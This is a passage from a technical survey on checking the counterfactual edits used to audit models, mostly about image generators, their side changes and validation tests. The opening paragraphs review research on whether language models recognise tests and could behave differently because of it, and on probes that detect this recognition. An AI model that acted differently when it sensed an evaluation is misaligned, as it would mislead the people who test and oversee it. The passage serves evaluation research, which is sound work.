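A model might also behave differently on an edited prompt because the prompt looks like a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model several questions about where the transcripts came from. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

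These scores measure whether models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they notice one unprompted or act differently because of it. Most of the tests were also complete benchmark tasks. Renaming two parameters in a real user's script probably doesn't make the prompt look more like a test, but a long scenario written by a language model might. If a generator has to write such a scenario, having it write both versions, as in double rewriting, should at least make them look similarly artificial.

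This measurement also depended on which model wrote the text. For transcripts of real use, the identity of the model that wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed. All six models in this part of the study judged Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most realistic. On average, they judged transcripts from their own family only slightly less test-like (0.498) than the others (0.521). Replacing up to nine of the last messages with the judging model's own text didn't remove the effect, so a generator's style can persist even when another model rewrites much of a conversation.

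*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Probes therefore seem able to detect whether a model recognizes a test without asking the model, but Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, shows that they may only detect what a test usually looks like.

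Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to separate exam questions from ordinary user prompts, then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the user prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewrites as exam questions. When DeepSeek-V3 only made the prompts more formal, the probe classified almost none of them as exam questions, so it was responding to the layout.

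An unintended change in the rewrites initially hid part of this effect. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in answers to the multiple-choice questions without being asked. With those answers present, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, it classified 94% to 95% as tests.

Devbunova also trained a probe on tests and user prompts in both formats, and it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten user prompts. The probe may have learned to recognise tests whatever their format, or it may have learned to recognise two sources: DeepSeek-V3, which wrote all the user prompts in exam format, and the single collection of dialogues that supplied all the informal test prompts. Testing the probe on rewrites by another model and on informal tests from another collection would help to show which.

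## How a counterfactual generator can be validated

Computing the editing error requires the ideal edit $x^*$. Without it, investigators can test properties that every correct generator must have, try the generator on models whose behaviour they already know, or compare its edits with real photographs.

### Three formal tests

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2023) turns three axioms of causal theory into tests for image generators. Let $g(x,a,a')$ be the image a generator returns when given an image $x$ with attributes $a$ and asked for attributes $a'$.

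- Composition: $g(x,a,a)=x$. A request for no change should change nothing. The score is the distance between the original and the returned picture, often after ten passes as well as one, because small faults build up.
- Reversibility: $g(g(x,a,a'),a',a)=x$. Undoing an edit should restore the original, and the score is again a distance.
- Effectiveness: the returned picture should have the attributes $a'$. Something has to read the attributes off the picture, and in practice this judge is usually a classifier.

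Reversibility is a fair test only if the edited picture still contains enough information to restore the original. If a generator removes a beard, nothing in the new picture shows what the beard looked like, so even a perfect generator would fail. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) leaves this test out because some edits can't be undone.

A generator that returns every picture unchanged gets a perfect score on the first two tests. When Monteiro and colleagues tried this on coloured handwritten digits, the judge found the requested digit only 10.5% of the time. A generator that produced a new digit without using the original had 97.1% effectiveness but a composition error of 19.0. An ordinary variational autoencoder had a composition error of 6.0 after one pass and 17.4 after ten, so by then its output was almost as far from the original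 as a new digit would be.

Published generators can leave their inputs almost unchanged. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025), an earlier diffusion method called DiffSCM had the best reversibility score of the methods compared on handwritten digits, but it produced the requested digit only 17% of the time. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the three scores can't rank two generators unless one clearly wins on all three.

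### Scores of recent generators

Most diffusion generators have a setting called guidance. The generator predicts the picture once with the requested attributes and once without them, then exaggerates the difference. Rasal and colleagues measured how guidance affects edits that add or remove glasses in small celebrity portraits. F1 measures the judge's agreement with the request, out of 100.

| Guidance | Glasses as requested (F1) | Reversibility error | Composition error |
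|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 0.084 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 0.211 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 0.297 | 0.196 |

Stronger guidance makes the edit more reliable but changes more of the face. Rasal and colleagues also found that smile edits sometimes removed hair or glasses. They reduced this problem by giving the generator four more attributes as inputs, including baldness and lipstick, and holding them fixed.

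*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) traces some of these side changes to guidance. The request includes every attribute, even those that should stay the same, and guidance exaggerates all of them. A request for a smiling young man can therefore make the man look more masculine as well as happier. In the paper's example pictures, strongly guided smile edits also made one person look older and added glasses.

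Their remedy is to guide only the attributes that should change. When they edited the patient's sex in chest X-rays, ordinary guidance raised a judge's AUROC for the other attributes by 10.7 points, while guiding only sex raised it by 0.6. A rise is bad here because it means that attributes that should have stayed the same became more obvious. An auditor who only checks whether the judge still classifies a face as male after a smile edit would count this exaggeration as a success, so the judge's numerical score is more useful than its yes/no classification.

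Melistas and colleagues added scores for realism and for making no more change than necessary. A hierarchical variational autoencoder, which stores a picture as codes at several levels of detail, did best on most of their tests. But it was the worst of three generators at leaving glasses unchanged when editing smiles. The judge's F1 for glasses after these edits was 0.88, compared with 0.94 and 0.96 for the other two. In their more complex test on faces, the most realistic images came from a GAN that did not preserve people's identities or backgrounds.

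These scores are for research generators that make small pictures from a fixed list of attributes. The best generator in the benchmark failed when Melistas and colleagues tried it at 256 by 256 pixels. An auditor who uses a commercial image editor that follows written instructions would have to run the tests again on that editor.

### A side change that passes all three tests

Monteiro and colleagues trained one generator on digits with random colours and another on digits whose colour depended on the digit. The second was almost as good at changing the digit, succeeding 94.7% of the time compared with 97.2% for the first. But its average colour error after a digit edit was 14.2 percentage points of the colour scale, compared with 1.5 for the first. This problem was obvious only because the researchers measured colour as well as whether the digit changed correctly.

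A generator can pass tests of composition, reversibility and effectiveness while making an unrequested change that nobody measures. Suppose it makes a face look ten years older whenever it adds glasses and ten years younger whenever it removes them. When asked for no change, it returns the picture exactly, so composition is perfect. Adding glasses and then removing them restores the original, so reversibility is perfect. The glasses always appear on request, so it also passes the effectiveness test unless apparent age is one of the attributes checked.

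*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter version of composition, which compares edits made one after another with the same edits made at once. This generator can also pass the stricter test, because the face ends up ten years older whether the generator adds glasses and then dyes the hair or makes both edits together.

The axioms can't exclude this generator because they hold in every causal model, including one in which glasses make people look older and the generator's edits would be correct. More training data may not settle which causal model describes our world, because two models can fit the same data and still give different counterfactuals (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*). Suppose half of people have freckles, whether or not they wear glasses. When adding glasses, one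 generator leaves freckles as they were, while another removes them from people who had them and adds them to people who didn't. Both produce the right share of freckled faces, so a test of realism can't tell them apart.

Vishnubhatla and colleagues also prove that if two generators always produce the requested attributes, no score that uses only those attributes can distinguish them. They propose an editor that changes a picture by the difference between the generator's predictions for the old and new attributes. If the old and new attributes are identical, the difference is zero and the editor returns the picture unchanged. Its perfect composition score therefore follows from its design and doesn't measure the quality of real edits.

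### Regenerating the picture without an edit

An investigator can also measure how much $f$ responds to the generator alone. In an invented example, $f$ gives a photograph a score of 0.40. The generator reproduces the photograph without any requested change, and this copy scores 0.50. The version with glasses scores 0.55. The total change then splits into two parts:

$$0.55-0.40=(0.50-0.40)+(0.55-0.50)=0.10+0.05.$$

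Two thirds of the apparent effect comes from passing the photograph through the generator, perhaps because $f$ responds to smoother skin. The remaining 0.05 is attributed to the edit. This uses the same reasoning as rewriting a text twice and relies on the same two assumptions about accidental changes.

The subtraction fails for the generator that ages people only when it adds glasses. Its unedited copy shows no ageing, so the remaining 0.05 could come entirely from age. The subtraction also fails if $f$ responds less to glasses on smooth skin than in a sharp photograph, because the result then underestimates the effect on real faces. For an editor that returns unedited pictures exactly, like the one Vishnubhatla and colleagues propose, the correction is zero, whatever else its edits change.

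The copy and the edit also need the same settings. In the glasses experiment by Rasal and colleagues, the composition error was almost six times as large with guidance set to 3 as with no guidance, so correcting a guided edit with an unguided copy could make the correction far too small. If the generator uses random noise, the investigator should use the same noise for both pictures or average over many copies.

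### Who judges the edit

People can notice side changes that no score measures, but only if the investigator asks an open enough question. The questions about the eight-face grids, for example, left out earrings. A better method would be to show some raters each original beside its edit, without telling them the edit's purpose, and ask them to list every difference. A second group could then rate the differences listed most often. Raters will still miss changes too faint to see, and they can't tell whether $f$ responds to the changes they find.

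Checking edits with a classifier takes less work, but a classifier that associates glasses with age, as the generator does, can count a failed edit as a success. If the generator ages a face without adding glasses, the classifier may still detect glasses because the face looks old.

Monteiro and colleagues measured how much biased training data reduces a judge's accuracy. Judges trained on digits with random colours misclassified 0.8% of the digits, compared with 9.3% when colour matched the digit in 99% of the training pictures. Sampling the training pictures so that every digit appeared equally often with every colour reduced that error rate to 3.3%. Using the biased judges changed the ranking of the generators only slightly, so such judges may be good enough for choosing between generators. They are much less suitable for showing that an edit changed nothing else. Investigators should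 test a judge on real photographs of rare combinations, such as young people with glasses, before relying on it.

The model under test is an especially unreliable measure of what an edit did to the picture. *CounterFlow* (2026) uses one classifier both to produce the counterfactuals and to compute the scores. This is a reasonable way to check whether the label flipped, but not whether a person would see the new feature.

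### Agreement between generators

A second generator can reveal errors in the first. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the changes in $f$'s output that the two generators produce for the same photograph and the same request. Each is the true effect plus that generator's editing error, so the true effect cancels when we subtract one from the other:

$$e_1-e_2=\text{error}_1-\text{error}_2.$$

When two generators give different estimates of the same quantity, at least one estimate must be wrong by at least half the difference. If one generator gives 0.15 and the other 0.05, at least one of them is wrong by 0.05 or more.

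Two generators can agree and both be wrong, because comparing their outputs doesn't reveal an error they share. For example, two generators trained on similar collections of photographs may well make people look older in the same way when they add glasses. Agreement between a diffusion editor and a person who pastes glasses onto the photograph by hand is better evidence, because the two methods have different weaknesses.

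### Models with known answers

An investigator can also run the whole procedure on a model whose correct answer is known. A negative control is a model $h$ that ignores the concept. For such a model $h(x^*)=h(x)$, so

$$h(x')-h(x)=h(x')-h(x^*),$$

and any change in its output is pure editing error. For glasses, one could train a classifier that receives only the lower half of each face. If adding glasses changes its output, the generator has altered the mouth or chin. The smile classifier without a planted gender bias was an approximate negative control for the search methods.

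A negative control can miss side changes that matter to $f$. For example, the half-face classifier can't respond to new wrinkles around the eyes. The control should therefore resemble $f$ as closely as possible, ideally with the same design and similar training data in which glasses are unrelated to the label. The investigator also has to check that the control ignores glasses, preferably on real photographs.

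A positive control is a model with a planted feature that the procedure should find. For some planted features, the size of the effect can also be measured directly. If the feature is a small tag in the corner of the picture, the investigator can paste in an exact copy and compare the result with the generator's edit. If pasting changes the output by 0.60 and the generator's edit changes it by 0.45, the procedure finds only three quarters of the effect. A tag is easier to draw than glasses or old age, so this is probably a best case.

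Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to tell bright squares from dark ones, and it relied mainly on the background. They then tested four search methods that all used the same kind of diffusion model. They scored how often each method's counterfactuals changed the background rather than the square, where 100 means as often as the classifier's real behaviour warranted. SCE scored 104, ACE 37, FastDiME 7 and DiME 0. A positive control therefore tests the generator and the search method together, and a pass with one search method doesn't show that another would pass.

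The result may not carry over to another model either. When a vision transformer replaced the smile classifier, which relied on a planted copyright tag, the share of SCE's flips that also worked on a copy of the classifier fell from 100% to 64%. Slow generation used to make it hard to run many such controls, since a method that makes 0.02 counterfactuals a second needs about 14 hours to make a thousand. Bender and Morik report that their method makes about 64 a second on the squares, and that retraining on the counterfactuals it generated removed 83% of the classifier's errors, close to SCE's 89%.

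### Real matched pairs

For some concepts, the investigator can obtain something close to $x^*$ without a generator. For example, they can photograph a person with and without glasses, seconds apart and in the same light. A generator can't have caused the difference in $f$'s output between the two photographs. A third photograph, again without glasses, shows how much the output varies just because the person moved.

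This doesn't need a large number of people. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.10 across people, the average over 50 pairs has a standard error of $0.10/\sqrt{50}\approx0.014$, which is small enough to distinguish a true effect of 0.05 from the generator's 0.15. If the generator gives 0.15 for these 50 people and the photographs give 0.05, the investigator can also subtract 0.10 from the generator's average for other people, provided they resemble the 50.

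An investigator can't photograph the same person with two skin tones, or at two ages on the same day. Real pairs for these concepts have to come from photographs of different people, who will also differ in unrecorded ways, or of the same person taken years apart. Such pairs can help check a generator's output, but they have their own weaknesses and shouldn't be treated as the correct answer.

### Correcting for confounding during training

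Many side changes come from correlations in the training data, so researchers have tried to remove these correlations during training. In CelebA's celebrity photographs, 56% of smiling people wear lipstick, compared with 38% of the others. A generator trained only on the smiling photographs will draw lipstick too often. In *DoubleGen*, Luedtke and Fukumizu (2025) train a generator to show what the whole collection would look like if everyone smiled.

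One way to do this is to weight each smiling photograph by one over the probability that a person with those attributes smiles. From the published percentages, about 58% of the people with lipstick smile and about 40% of those without it do. The weights are therefore about 1.7 and 2.5, which bring the share of lipstick down from 56% to the 47% in the whole collection. Another way is to train an auxiliary model that draws a smiling photograph for a person with given attributes, and use it for everyone. DoubleGen combines the two. For each person, the training loss is

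$$s\,w\,\bigl[\ell(y)-\ell(\hat y)\bigr]+\ell(\hat y),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the person smiles and 0 otherwise, $w$ is the weight, $y$ the real photograph, $\hat y$ the one from the auxiliary model, and $\ell$ the generator's usual loss.

If the auxiliary model is right, the two losses in the bracket are equal on average, and the last term is an average over everybody. If the weights are right, the weighted $\ell(\hat y)$ cancels the last term on average and leaves the correctly weighted loss on the real photographs. The method is called doubly robust because only one of the two has to be right.

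Luedtke and Fukumizu tested this by training the auxiliary model, the weights or both on data with too many dark-haired people. They measured the distance between generated and target faces, scaled so that a generator trained only on smiling faces scored 1. DoubleGen scored 0.86 when both parts were good, 0.86 with a bad auxiliary model and 0.85 with bad weights. Using the auxiliary model alone, the score rose to 1.90 when that model was bad. When both parts were bad, DoubleGen scored 1.01, so on this measure it was no better than the generator trained only on smiling faces. They also fine-tuned a small language model on Amazon reviews, using an invented intervention so that they knew the right answer. Ordinary training produced far too few book reviews, a problem DoubleGen largely avoided.

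The method needs three assumptions. First, the recorded attributes must include everything that affects both smiling and the rest of the picture. If people smile more in bright light and nobody recorded the light, the generator will also brighten a face when it adds a smile. Second, every kind of person must have some chance of smiling, or the generator will have no smiling photographs of that kind of person to learn from. Third, the photograph of somebody who already smiles must be the same one we would have seen if everybody had to smile.

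DoubleGen also generates a new population rather than editing a given photograph. An investigator could compare $f$'s average output over a population where everyone smiles with its average over one where nobody does. This would estimate the average effect of smiling on $f$'s output, but not the effect for any one face.

*Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (Kim, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to changes with many possible values, such as the dose of a drug. The generator is also meant to work in new settings, such as another hospital, so the paper assumes that some summary of the person and the intervention predicts the outcome in the same way everywhere. The data must contain enough examples of every intervention of interest. The error bound has a term proportional to the product of the squared errors of the weights and the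 outcome model. If each error is 0.1, this product is $0.1^2\times0.1^2=0.0001$, whereas a method that relies on the outcome model alone has a term proportional to $0.1^2=0.01$. The paper offers theorems rather than image experiments, so it is unclear how much of this advantage would remain in practice.

### An order for the checks

The investigator can claim without any checks that $f$ responds to this particular edited picture, because that is a direct measurement. The checks are needed for claims about the concept. It makes sense to start with the ones that take little work and can stop an audit early.

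1. Check on a sample that the requested change is there, using people or a judge tested on rare combinations. If it is, a result near zero no longer has failed edits as its obvious explanation.
2. Regenerate the originals without an edit, at the same settings. The investigator can then claim that the result is more than a response to the generator's general style. Reversibility is worth adding for edits that can be undone.
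3. Ask people to list unrequested differences, then test on real photographs whether $f$ responds to the common ones. This supports the claim that no visible and frequent side change explains the result.
4. Run a negative and a positive control that resemble $f$. If both come out right, the procedure can find an effect of this kind and doesn't invent one in a similar model.
5. Repeat the edits with an unrelated method. Agreement makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to one generator, and disagreement gives a minimum size for the error.
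6. Compare the result with real matched pairs where they exist. Only at this point can the investigator claim a size for the concept effect without relying on the generator, and the claim covers people like those in the photographs.

A generator with doubly robust training needs the same checks, applied to groups of pictures instead of pairs. If the first three checks fail, finding a better generator or using a simpler edit is usually a better use of time than running the other three.
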